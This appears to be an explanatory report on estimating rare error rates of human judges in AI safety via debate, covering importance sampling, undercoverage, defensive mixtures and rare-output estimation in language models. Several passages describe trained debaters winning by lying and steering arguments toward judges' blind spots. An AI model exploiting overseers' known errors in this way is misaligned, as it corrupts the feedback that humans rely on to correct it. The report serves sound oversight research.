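# Adversarial search and importance sampling for estimating rare errors of human judges

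## What is a rare failure of a human judge, and why does debate depend on its rate?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judge decides which has the better case, and the developers train both systems on that decision. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, a research field that studies how to give accurate feedback to systems that can do more than their supervisors. Debate can still work if the judge makes mistakes, provided they are rare, but the rate of rare mistakes is hard to measure. If a judge errs on one argument in a thousand, a researcher who picks arguments at random may well collect several hundred verdicts without seeing an error.

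Researchers can instead use targeted methods to search for the errors. They can write arguments meant to mislead the judge (red-teaming), or sample more of the arguments that look hard. They can also use importance sampling, which means drawing suspicious arguments more often than they normally occur and correcting for the excess afterwards. Nobody seems to have tried these methods directly on human judges of debates. Current knowledge of them comes from statistical theory, experiments on language models, debate studies with people, and human inspection work such as radiology.

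### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the original rules. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument down to a statement that the judge can assess, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice.

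The hope that honest argument wins rests on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and the judge never has to understand the whole problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a software example of how far debate can narrow a dispute. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step that calls a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can now settle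 the dispute by looking up a version number.

If the judge gets that lookup wrong, the debater who lied receives the reward, and training strengthens whatever produced the lie.

### The judge as an oracle

Theorists describe the judge as an oracle, a term from computational complexity theory for a black box that answers a question in one step. In much of this work, the oracle cannot be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct.

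*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debater who reviews the research on caffeine and learning. The debater excludes a study as flawed and states a probability of 3/4 that a human would agree about the flaw. If the other debater objects, the question goes to human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. If three quarters of people see a flaw that isn't there, the debater who predicted their mistake wins. The paper's closing section acknowledges that human judgement is fallible and leaves open whether the results could hold with an oracle that errs on some limited subset of questions.

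Geoffrey Irving proposed a model for that case in a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He writes the judge as a random oracle

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers, and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. H is random because people are: the same question may get a yes on Monday and a no on Tuesday. His assumption about errors is that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions x drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. (Errors in known places are a separate matter, which he hopes to handle by other means.) He wants an assumption that is sensible on its face, that experiments can check, and that protocol designers can use; his own protocol uses it by letting one debater overrule a small fraction of the judgments.

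An experimenter needs something slightly finer. In a debate, the "question" that reaches the judge is typically one disputed claim together with what the debaters said about it, and it is simplest to call this an argument. Let e(x) be the probability that the judge's decision on argument x differs from the correct answer. If a study recruits many judges, e(x) also averages over which of them happens to read x. The error rate is then the average of e(x) over the target distribution p, the one for which the researcher wants to know the rate (Irving's μ):

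ε = Σ p(x) · e(x).

This average is close but not identical to Irving's "fraction of questions on which H is wrong". The two agree when every e(x) is either 0 or 1. But a judge who errs 0.1% of the time on every argument also has ε = 0.1%, even though that judge isn't reliably wrong on any argument. The average does guarantee that arguments with e(x) of one half or more make up at most 2ε of the distribution.

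All this assumes that a correct answer exists. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, also assumes that the quality of an AI's output is knowable in theory, even when no one can discern it right away. Scoring a judgment when nobody has the correct answer is a separate practical problem.

### Slips and systematic errors

In a simple example, two groups of judges evaluate two arguments that come up equally often. The careless judges occasionally misread an argument, whichever one they see. The misled judges always judge argument 1 correctly, but a fallacy in argument 2 fools most of them.

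| | e(x), argument 1 | e(x), argument 2 | Average, one judge | Average, majority of 11 | Average, majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless judges | 30% | 30% | 30% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Misled judges | 0% | 60% | 30% | 38% | 49% |

A researcher who records one verdict per argument sees a 30% error rate among both the careless judges and the misled ones. Majority voting nearly eliminates the careless judges' errors but raises the misled judges' error rate, because a vote pushes the verdict on each argument towards what most judges already think. Repeated judging therefore distinguishes random slips, which it reduces, from systematic errors, which remain.

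The same contrast holds at the rates that matter for debate. Among 1,000 equally common arguments, a careless judge might err with probability 0.1% on each, while a misled judge always gets the same one wrong and the other 999 right. Both have ε = 0.1%. A majority vote of three independent judges reduces the careless rate to about three in a million but leaves the misled rate at one in a thousand.

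Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras build this kind of averaging into their protocol. They assume that each answer from the oracle is an independent draw, and the verifier asks it about the same disputed step repeatedly. Their proof uses 192 · d² · log 100 repetitions, where d is 150 times a constant K that measures how sensitive the final result is to changes in the judgments. For K = 1, this is about 20 million judgments of one question, so the formula is not a practical guide to how many judgments to collect. The independence assumption is as doubtful as the constant, since asking more people who share a misconception will not average out their error.

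A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. In its sketch of one for debate, UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training and worries only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions. The institute's research agenda also lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error. Because a model of the human judge replaces people during most of training, the safety case needs separate limits on people's systematic error relative to reality and the model's systematic error relative to people. The second limit would not catch a blind spot that the model had learned from people.

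ε alone therefore does not fully describe a judge's errors. A researcher who finds one error in 1,000 verdicts cannot tell which kind it was until several more people have judged the same argument.

### Why a small rate still matters

In the 2018 game the judge gives one verdict per debate. Later protocols call for many more. If n judgments are independent and each is wrong with probability ε, the chance of at least one error is

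1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of ε = 0.1%, the chance of at least one error is 9.5% over n = 100 judgments and 63% over n = 1,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 judgments, the judge would need an error rate of about 0.01%.

Values of n around 1,000 are realistic. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one sub-claim to contest. They repeat this to a depth d, where a human judges the last sub-claim. If Alice is lying, Bob catches her in a single run with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive each split is, so they have to repeat the whole debate on the order of ρᵈ times. With ρ = 4, the value in one of the paper's examples, and a depth of 5, that is 1,024 runs before a further logarithmic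 factor, and each run that reaches full depth ends in a human judgment. At ε = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,024 judgments is wrong is 64%. If Alice loses the debate whenever Bob catches her in any one run, a single mistaken judgment is enough to defeat her when she is honest. Li and colleagues treat the human answers as given, so their guarantee doesn't cover this case.

The damage a single error does depends on the argument it occurs in. In Li and colleagues' running example, a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, the judge would have to wrongly reject 17 of them to flip the majority. If she says that 50 do, Bob has to check all 50, and one wrong verdict overturns the claim. At an error rate of ε = 0.1%, that would happen to an honest Alice about 5% of the time. Li and colleagues let Bob win by showing that an argument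 is this fragile.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask for a similar robustness. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to an ε-fraction of the oracle's answers change, and suggest that designers could achieve this through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Their ε is a fraction of the queries in one computation, whereas Irving's is the fraction of wrong answers across a whole distribution of questions. A judge with an excellent error rate in Irving's sense could therefore be wrong on every query of a particular computation, if those queries all fall within the 0.1% of questions the judge gets wrong.

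### Natural and induced distributions

That coincidence is a real possibility because debaters choose what the judge sees. Irving distinguishes two distributions on which errors could be measured. The natural distribution consists of the questions or arguments that people ordinarily meet, and the induced distribution consists of those that reach the judge after the debaters have been trained to win. Suppose a judge always errs on 0.1% of natural arguments and never errs on the rest. If trained debaters steer one exchange in ten towards that 0.1%, the error rate on the induced distribution is at least 10%, a hundred times higher, although e(x) has not changed for any x. Irving worries about the extreme version, in which most of the induced distribution lies within the small fraction of the natural distribution where the judge errs.

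The 2018 debate paper gives an early example of the effect, using a small neural network as the judge. Irving and colleagues trained the network to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and its errors were spread fairly widely across the digits. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first task was to pick one digit out of ten and the second was to choose between two claims, and the judge wasn't human. Still, debate helped overall while concentrating the remaining failures on a few digits.

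Irving points out that researchers can observe the induced distribution in the behaviour of trained debaters, while the natural distribution may be unknown. Most experiments so far have had no trained debaters to observe. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), for instance, reports tests without debate training and notes that the theory gives guarantees only after training has converged.

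### Finding a failure, estimating the rate, bounding the rate

"Testing the judge" can mean any of these, and success at one of them does not carry over to the others.

Red-teaming can find failures, and so can a search that uses a surrogate judge, a model that predicts human verdicts and can screen far more arguments than people could read. A designer can use one confirmed failure to retrain the judges or, as UK AISI suggests, let debaters block the types of claim on which people are likely to go wrong. But one failure helps little in estimating ε. A failure on argument x shows only that ε is at least p(x) · e(x), and if x would come up once in a billion debates, that lower bound is at most one in a billion. A red team's success rate, such as 30 of 100 arguments, doesn't help either, because it depends on the team's skill and its choice of arguments.

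To estimate the rate, a researcher has to know how likely each argument was to enter the sample. Importance sampling, stratified sampling and the other rare-event methods are all designed to estimate the rate. In stratified sampling, the researcher takes separate samples from groups such as "suspected hard" and "suspected easy", then weights each group's result by how common the group is. Researchers can still use what a red team or a surrogate judge has learned to decide where to sample more heavily.

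Irving assumes an error rate of at most ε, so debate theory requires an upper bound on that rate. With human judges, the bound can hold only at a stated level of confidence. Uniform sampling is the simplest way to get such a bound. If about 3,000 independent judgments contain no errors, the researcher can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.1%, without knowing where errors might lie. Importance sampling and stratification can also give bounds, possibly from fewer judgments, but only if they don't leave any error-prone kind of argument almost unsampled. A red team that finds no errors provides no bound, since it may have searched in the wrong places.

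Nobody has settled which value of ε to aim for, and the 0.1% used here is only an illustration. UK AISI lists what level of systematic error would be "low enough" as an unresolved point in its safety case. One option, raised in the discussion under Irving's post, is to increase the protocol's allowance for errors until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then reduce it slightly. This would set ε by what the protocol can tolerate, and experiments would then have to test whether human judges meet it.

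## How much can importance sampling save over uniform sampling?

In uniform sampling, a researcher draws n arguments from the target distribution p, shows each one to a judge and counts the errors. The share of wrong judgments is an unbiased estimate of ε, whatever the mix of slips and systematic errors, so the only difficulty is noise. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of ε itself, is

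√((1 − ε) / (nε)).

Owen's lecture on simulation methods, *Monte Carlo* (2018), gives a rule of thumb that estimating an error rate ε with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/ε samples. At ε = 0.1%, that is 100,000 judgments, of which about 100 would be errors.

An upper bound on ε takes fewer judgments. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of n judgments without an error would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. So 3,000 error-free judgments give a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. By the rule of three, the 95% bound after n error-free judgments is roughly 3/n. But even a judge with a true error rate of 0.05% would get through 3,000 judgments without a mistake only 22% of the time. A study that allows one mistake needs about 4,700 judgments to reach the same bound.

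In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid each participant a base of $4.50 to judge one debate in a session of about 15 minutes. At that rate, 3,000 judgments would cost $13,500 and 100,000 would cost $450,000. Participants also earned $0.50 for a correct verdict. Nearly all judges who are right 99.9% of the time would earn this bonus, which brings the totals to about $15,000 and $500,000. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 submissions because the participant had failed a check on the story or read too fast, so a researcher should plan to recruit about 8% more people than the formulas give.

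A university group could afford the bound but probably not the estimate, and neither figure includes the cost of establishing the correct answers. Both costs rise in proportion as the target ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01%, the bound alone costs $135,000.

### Weighting the judgments

To oversample suspicious arguments, the researcher draws from a proposal distribution q instead of p. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the judge errs on the i-th argument and 0 otherwise. The researcher multiplies each Yᵢ by the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and takes the average:

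ε̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · Yᵢ.

Suppose an argument has probability 1 in 10,000 under p and 1 in 100 under q. Its weight is 0.01, so an error on it counts as one hundredth of an error. This corrects for the argument appearing 100 times as often under q as under p.

The estimate is right on average because argument x comes up with probability q(x), the judge then errs with probability e(x), and the error counts for p(x)/q(x). The expected value of each term is

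Σ q(x) · e(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) · e(x) = ε.

The q's cancel only where q(x) is above zero. The estimator is therefore unbiased if q gives some probability to every argument that can occur under p and on which the judge can err. It may leave out arguments that the judge always gets right. If q leaves out some error-prone arguments, the estimate will on average be too low by the amount those arguments contribute to ε, and collecting more judgments from the same q won't correct this.

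### The best proposal

Any proposal that meets this condition gives the right answer on average, but some give far noisier estimates than others. The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (Σ p(x)² e(x)/q(x) − ε²).

The sum in this formula is the second moment of a single weighted judgment, and a good proposal makes it small. Under uniform sampling, where q = p, it equals ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows how far it can fall:

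Σ p(x)² e(x)/q(x) ≥ (Σ p(x) √e(x))².

The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√e(x), so this is the best proposal. The estimator's second moment is then the square of the average of √e(x) under p. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, proved this for computer simulations whose output varies from run to run. A human judge resembles such a simulation because verdicts vary too. Because of the square root, an argument on which judges always err should be oversampled only ten times as heavily as one on which they err 1% of the time, even though its error rate is a hundred times as high.

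If the judge's verdicts never vary, every e(x) is 0 or 1 and the best q draws only arguments the judge gets wrong. Each has weight ε, so a single judgment would give the exact error rate. But nobody can construct this q without already knowing the error rate, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) points out for engineering problems of the same form.

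The formula also shows that targeting saves nothing unless e(x) differs between arguments. If every argument has the same e(x) = ε, the average of √e(x) is √ε and its square is ε. The best proposal is then p itself, and any other q makes the estimate worse.

To see how large those differences must be, suppose all errors fall within a share h of the arguments under p and are equally likely throughout that share. With ε = 0.1% and the best possible proposal, estimating ε with a 10% relative error takes about 100(h/ε − 1) judgments.

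| Share of arguments on which errors occur (h) | Error probability on those arguments | Judgments for a 10% relative error | Base pay at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 99,900 | $450,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 9,900 | $45,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 900 | $4,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 100 | $450 |

A modest background rate of slips eliminates most of these potentially enormous savings. Suppose judges always err on 0.05% of arguments and slip with probability 0.05% on every other argument, so that ε is again 0.1%. Even the best proposal now needs about 52,000 judgments. It has to spend about 98% of its draws on ordinary arguments, because half of all errors occur there and nothing distinguishes the ones that judges will get wrong.

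One solution is to have three people judge each argument and score the majority verdict. If they slip independently, slips so rarely make the majority wrong that the best proposal needs only about 640 arguments, or 1,900 judgments. The study then measures the error rate of a panel of three (about 0.05% here) rather than that of a single judge. That may be the more useful number for debate, given UK AISI's focus on systematic errors.

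### Learning where the errors are

All of these figures assume that the researcher knows e(x), but a real study has to estimate it. Chen and Choe propose a two-stage method, in which the researcher first runs a pilot and fits a regression that predicts e(x) from features of x, then draws the remaining sample from a proposal based on those predictions. Chen and Choe show that if the regression has the right form, the pilot should grow in proportion to n^(2/3). For n = 3,000, ignoring the constant of proportionality, that is about 200 judgments. At ε = 0.1%, four out of five uniformly drawn pilots of that size would contain no errors to fit the regression to.

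Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, faced this problem with AI agents in simulators. Their simulated humanoid had to stay standing, and a typical trained version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting positions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training had used. The researchers therefore trained a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often, and used it to build the sampling distribution q.

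To get within a factor of three of a simulated humanoid's true failure rate 95% of the time, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and uniform sampling needed 510,000, a 34-fold saving. For a simulated racing car, the numbers were 750 and 11,000, a 14-fold saving. Up to 20 million random episodes per agent confirmed that these estimates were accurate, but a check of that size is not feasible with human judges.

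The nearest equivalent for debate would be to learn from people who make more mistakes, such as untrained or hurried judges. That would work only if careful judges err on the same kinds of arguments, but less often. Uesato and colleagues make the same assumption about their weaker agents and acknowledge that the method fails without it.

A good proposal distribution for estimating the error rate also differs from a good search strategy. Uesato and colleagues note that the quickest way to find a failure is to test the single most failure-prone case repeatedly, which would reveal almost nothing about ε. However, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding failures, because a study that finds none will estimate the rate as zero.

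### Undercoverage

A study can find many errors and still produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose judges always err on two types of argument. Type A, perhaps a quotation taken out of context, makes up 0.02% of arguments under p. Type B, perhaps a subtle misuse of a statistic, makes up 0.08%, so ε = 0.1%. The researcher knows about type A and designs q so that half of all draws are type A. Nobody has thought of type B, which happens to be a hundred times less common under q than under p, at 0.0008% of draws.

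In a study of 1,000 draws, the chance of seeing no type B argument is 99.2%. The typical study records about 500 errors, all of type A and each with a weight of 0.0004. It reports an error rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.019% to 0.021%, when the true rate is 0.1%, five times as high. In the other 0.8% of studies, a type B argument with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%, a hundred times too high. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all possible studies is exactly 0.1%, but practically every individual study will give a wrong answer.

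Undercoverage means that the sampling distribution q gives too little probability to some arguments on which the judge errs. It can also develop during a study if the researcher keeps adjusting q towards the errors found so far. Owen demonstrates this with a popular adaptive method on a problem with two equally important failure regions. The sampler concentrated on one region and missed the other, so it underestimated the failure probability by about half. A red team could similarly underestimate judge error if it keeps writing variations on its first successful trick.

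The usual diagnostics don't reliably catch it. The most common one is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted judgments that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Owen gives an example in which it works well. He wanted the probability that a ten-task software project would take more than 70 days, when its expected duration was about 18. His first proposal made every task four times as long. Out of 10,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one project carried 43% of the total weight. He then stretched only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, and ran 200,000 simulations. This gave an effective sample size of about 7,500 and a variance some 1,200 times lower than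 that of uniform sampling.

In the example with types A and B, however, the typical study has an effective sample size of about 500 out of 1,000, which looks acceptable. The arguments whose large weights would reveal the problem are not in the sample.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the estimated variance can mislead in the same way. They prove that a researcher who stops once the estimated variance falls below a fixed tolerance will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem is a warning about the stopping rule in principle. They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total weight instead, and treating a share below about 1% as a good sign. But they give a counterexample to this test, in which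 half of the target distribution is on one point that the proposal distribution almost never samples. The typical study of types A and B would also pass the test, with a largest share of 0.2%.

### How many draws a given proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out how large a sample importance sampling requires. Their answer is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a rare failure, the two distributions to compare are the proposal and the target distribution restricted to failures. In terms of judge errors, this becomes

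n ≈ exp(average of ln(w(x)/ε)),

where the average runs over the errors that judges would make under p. For uniform sampling every weight is 1 and the formula gives 1/ε, or 1,000 judgments at ε = 0.1%, which is the same order of magnitude as the rule of three. A proposal improves on this if most errors fall on arguments with weights well below 1.

For types A and B the formula gives about 8,300, which is too low because 94% of studies of that size would see no type B argument. The theorem is sharp only when the logarithms of the weights lie close to their average, and here they are far apart. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) gave an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*: the estimate converges on the true rate if and only if n becomes much larger than w(x)/ε for practically all of the errors that would occur under p. For type B, w(x)/ε is 100,000,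 compared with 1,000 for every error under uniform sampling. By this standard the targeted study needs a hundred times as many judgments as a uniform one, even though its judges err 500 times as often.

Both results describe how the required sample size grows, but neither gives a method for choosing n. Owen calculated that a 95% guarantee from the bounds of Chatterjee and Diaconis would take more than 6 trillion times exp(D) samples. Researchers also can't compute the weights of errors that nobody has discovered.

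### Defensive mixtures

Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a simple safeguard. The researcher draws a share λ of the arguments from p and the rest from q, so that the actual proposal is

λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x).

The mixture density λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x) is never smaller than λp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance is therefore at most about 1/λ times that of uniform sampling, however badly the researcher chooses q. Hesterberg generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5, using higher values when he is less confident in q.

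When q is good, a small λ increases the error only slightly. Hesterberg simulated estimating a 1% tail probability from 40 draws. Compared with uniform sampling, a well-chosen q reduced the mean squared error 36-fold, a mixture with λ = 0.1 reduced it 33-fold, and a mixture with λ = 0.5 reduced it 19-fold.

The table below applies defensive mixtures to two of the cases above, both with ε = 0.1%. In the first, q gives type B very little probability. In the second, all errors fall in a subset containing 1% of the arguments, and q covers exactly that subset.

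| Share drawn from p (λ) | Weight of a type B error | Studies of 1,000 draws that see no type B | Judgments for a 10% relative error, q almost misses type B | Judgments for a 10% relative error, q well chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% | 8,000,000 | 900 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 92% | 730,000 | 1,010 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 67% | 160,000 | 1,880 |
| 100% (uniform) | 1 | 45% | 100,000 | 99,900 |

With a mixture of λ = 0.1, a study needs about 12% more draws if q is good and an eleventh as many if q is bad. But the mixture doesn't make a small study reliable. With 1,000 draws from this mixture, 92% of studies still miss type B completely and report about a fifth of the true rate. Only about 100 of their arguments come from p, and type B makes up 0.08% of ordinary arguments, so those 100 are very unlikely to include any.

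As a related precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a uniform study and a targeted study side by side. The researcher uses the uniform estimate if that study finds at least several failures, and the targeted estimate otherwise. Together, the two studies never need more than twice as many samples as uniform sampling alone. But when the budget is too small for uniform sampling to find several failures, the researcher has to rely on the targeted estimate, along with any undercoverage it has.

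Importance sampling can't improve on uniform sampling for an upper bound that makes no assumption about where errors lie. Suppose a targeted study of n judgments finds no errors. The unseen errors could all lie where the weight is largest, so the researcher can conclude only that ε is below about 3W/n, where W is the largest weight. W can't be less than 1, because the weights average 1 under q, and it equals 1 only when q = p. With a defensive mixture at λ = 0.1, W can be nearly 10, so a bound of 0.1% takes up to 30,000 judgments instead of 3,000. To do better than uniform sampling, the researcher has to assume something about the errors, such as that at least half of them fall on arguments that look suspicious. The bound is then only as trustworthy as that assumption. Debate theory requires an upper bound on ε, so this limits what importance sampling can contribute to it.

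### Where the probabilities come from

To weight each argument x in the sample, the researcher needs the ratio p(x)/q(x). When a language model writes the arguments, the researcher can in principle compute both p(x) and q(x). The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole argument is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If p is the ordinary debater and q is the same model with altered parameters or an added instruction to mislead, the researcher can compute the finished argument's probability under each and divide the first by the second.

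This ratio is a product of hundreds of smaller ratios, one for each token. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), who use altered language models as proposals in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that modest differences at each token can compound into very uneven weights. If each token of a 300-token argument is 2% more likely under p than under q, the argument's weight is 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. If the ratios vary independently by about 10% from token to token, 1,000 judgments have an effective sample size of about 50 for 300-token arguments and about 7 for 500-token arguments. A debate transcript with several turns on each side can easily be longer than that. The weights vary much less if the researcher changes only how often each question comes up and leaves the debaters alone, because the token probabilities then cancel.

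When a human red-team member invents a misleading argument, nobody can say how likely that person was to write those exact words, or how likely the words were to appear in an ordinary debate. A language model could assign the text a probability, but only the probability that the model would write it. The argument therefore has no usable importance weight, and a judge's error on it can't contribute to the estimate.

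A researcher can do importance sampling without any of these probabilities by targeting how arguments are selected and leaving how they are written unchanged. Uesato and colleagues drew their test cases this way. To apply the method to judges, the researcher first collects a large pool of arguments from p. A predictor gives each argument a score f(x), which estimates e(x), and the researcher keeps the argument with probability √f(x). If the scores are accurate, the kept arguments follow the best proposal. Each kept argument's weight is the average of √f over the pool divided by its own √f(x), so the researcher doesn't need to know p(x). Inaccurate scores don't bias the final estimate as long as f(x) is never zero where the judge might err, so it is sensible to set a minimum score above zero.

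This works for arguments by people as well as by models, and a red team can help by supplying examples to train the predictor. But the pool has to be big, because to obtain 900 different arguments from a suspicious 1%, the researcher must collect and score about 90,000. A language model can write that many for far less than it would cost to have people judge them. For human-written arguments, the researcher would need an existing archive of that size that is representative of p.

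## How well do rare-event methods work on language models, where the true rate is known?

A research group can afford to run a small language model on billions of inputs. Researchers can therefore count how often a rare output occurs, treat that frequency as the true rate, and check how close an estimate that takes less compute comes to it. Most evidence on how accurate rare-event methods are with text comes from such checks.

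In some of these experiments, researchers feed random inputs to a fixed model and estimate how often it gives a particular output. The model then corresponds to the judge in a debate. In other experiments, the model writes text and a fixed rule determines whether the text counts as a failure, so the model corresponds to the debater and the rule to the judge. A method that requires access to the judge's internals can't be used on human judges, but one that requires access only to the debater's internals could still work, because real debaters would also be models.

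### Random inputs to a small model

Wu and Hilton built the first benchmark of this type. They fed random strings of tokens to three small transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. The strings came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal digits, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish words. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token. To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random strings, about 4.3 billion, for every model and distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many calls, uniform sampling would usually estimate the rate as zero.

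A transformer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the highest logit wins. Researchers can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change a logit. Wu and Hilton's simpler importance sampler works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random strings.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, raises the target's logit on average.
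3. Make the helpful tokens more likely, multiplying each token's probability by exp(s/T), where s is its average contribution and T sets how aggressive the change is.
4. Draw a new batch from the changed distribution, compute a weighted estimate, and repeat.

The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all batches. Because this sampler treats positions separately, it can't account for tokens that matter only in combination. The other importance sampler, which can, takes a random walk from a starting string using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the suggestion. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit strings in proportion to p(x) · exp(logit/T), so it spends most of its time on strings that are both plausible and close to producing the target.

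The two extrapolation methods estimate the failure rate without searching for a failing input. One records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on ordinary strings, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the shortfall is zero. The other splits each vector of activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes its logits, into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns n real strings into n² synthetic vectors, so 65,536 model calls yield up to 4.3 billion, as many as the samples Wu and Hilton used to measure the true rates. The method works only to the extent that the two parts are independent.

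Both importance samplers beat the pairing method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat Wu and Hilton's stand-in for uniform sampling, which gives the same well-chosen constant for every target. The simpler importance sampler was better on the smaller models and the random-walk sampler was better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in a larger model. The simpler sampler also did much better on Spanish text, while the random-walk sampler did better on hexadecimal strings.

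Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because search can't find some failures. Their example is a model that outputs the cryptographic hash of its input. No search will find an input with a chosen hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But the probability is easy to calculate if you treat the hash as a random number.

In one respect, the ranking makes the importance samplers look better than they are. Many of their raw estimates were exactly zero, where Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, choosing the curve's shape to minimise the error against the true rates. They tested the curve on targets left out of the fit, so the adjustment is legitimate, but it requires knowing the true rates of many similar events. A researcher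 studying human judges doesn't have those rates, so couldn't correct the zeros this way.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages. The researcher needs a score that measures how close a sample is to the event, and a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, the last of which marks the event itself. The probability is then a product of much larger conditional probabilities:

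P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) · P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) · ...

If a tenth of the samples pass each of five successive thresholds, the event has probability 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. The researcher draws 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and sets the first threshold, L₁, at the lowest score among them. The researcher then copies those 100 and varies the copies slightly, rejecting any change that takes a copy below L₁, until there are 1,000 varied samples. The 100 with the highest scores are kept to set the next threshold, and the process repeats.

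With five rounds of 1,000 samples, splitting would have a relative error of about 21% if the samples in each round were independent. Uniform sampling would need 2.2 million samples to match it. The saving is smaller for more common events. At a rate of 0.1%, three rounds of 1,000 samples give a relative error of about 16%, and uniform sampling needs 37,000 samples to match it, about twelve times as many. Both error figures are optimistic because copies of the same sample resemble each other.

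*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Parulekar and Liu found that on the rarest targets, the importance samplers often failed to find any input that triggered the target token, and returned zero. They attribute this to text being hard to search because it doesn't allow small steps, so they searched the activations instead, which are continuous.

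Parulekar and Liu score each activation vector by the margin between the target's logit and the best competing logit, and the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. Their algorithm keeps a population of these vectors, discards those with the lowest margins, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies. The changes favour activations that look typical of the input distribution, according to a heavy-tailed curve fitted to real activations. In their tuning runs, using a bell curve instead typically gave about five times the loss.

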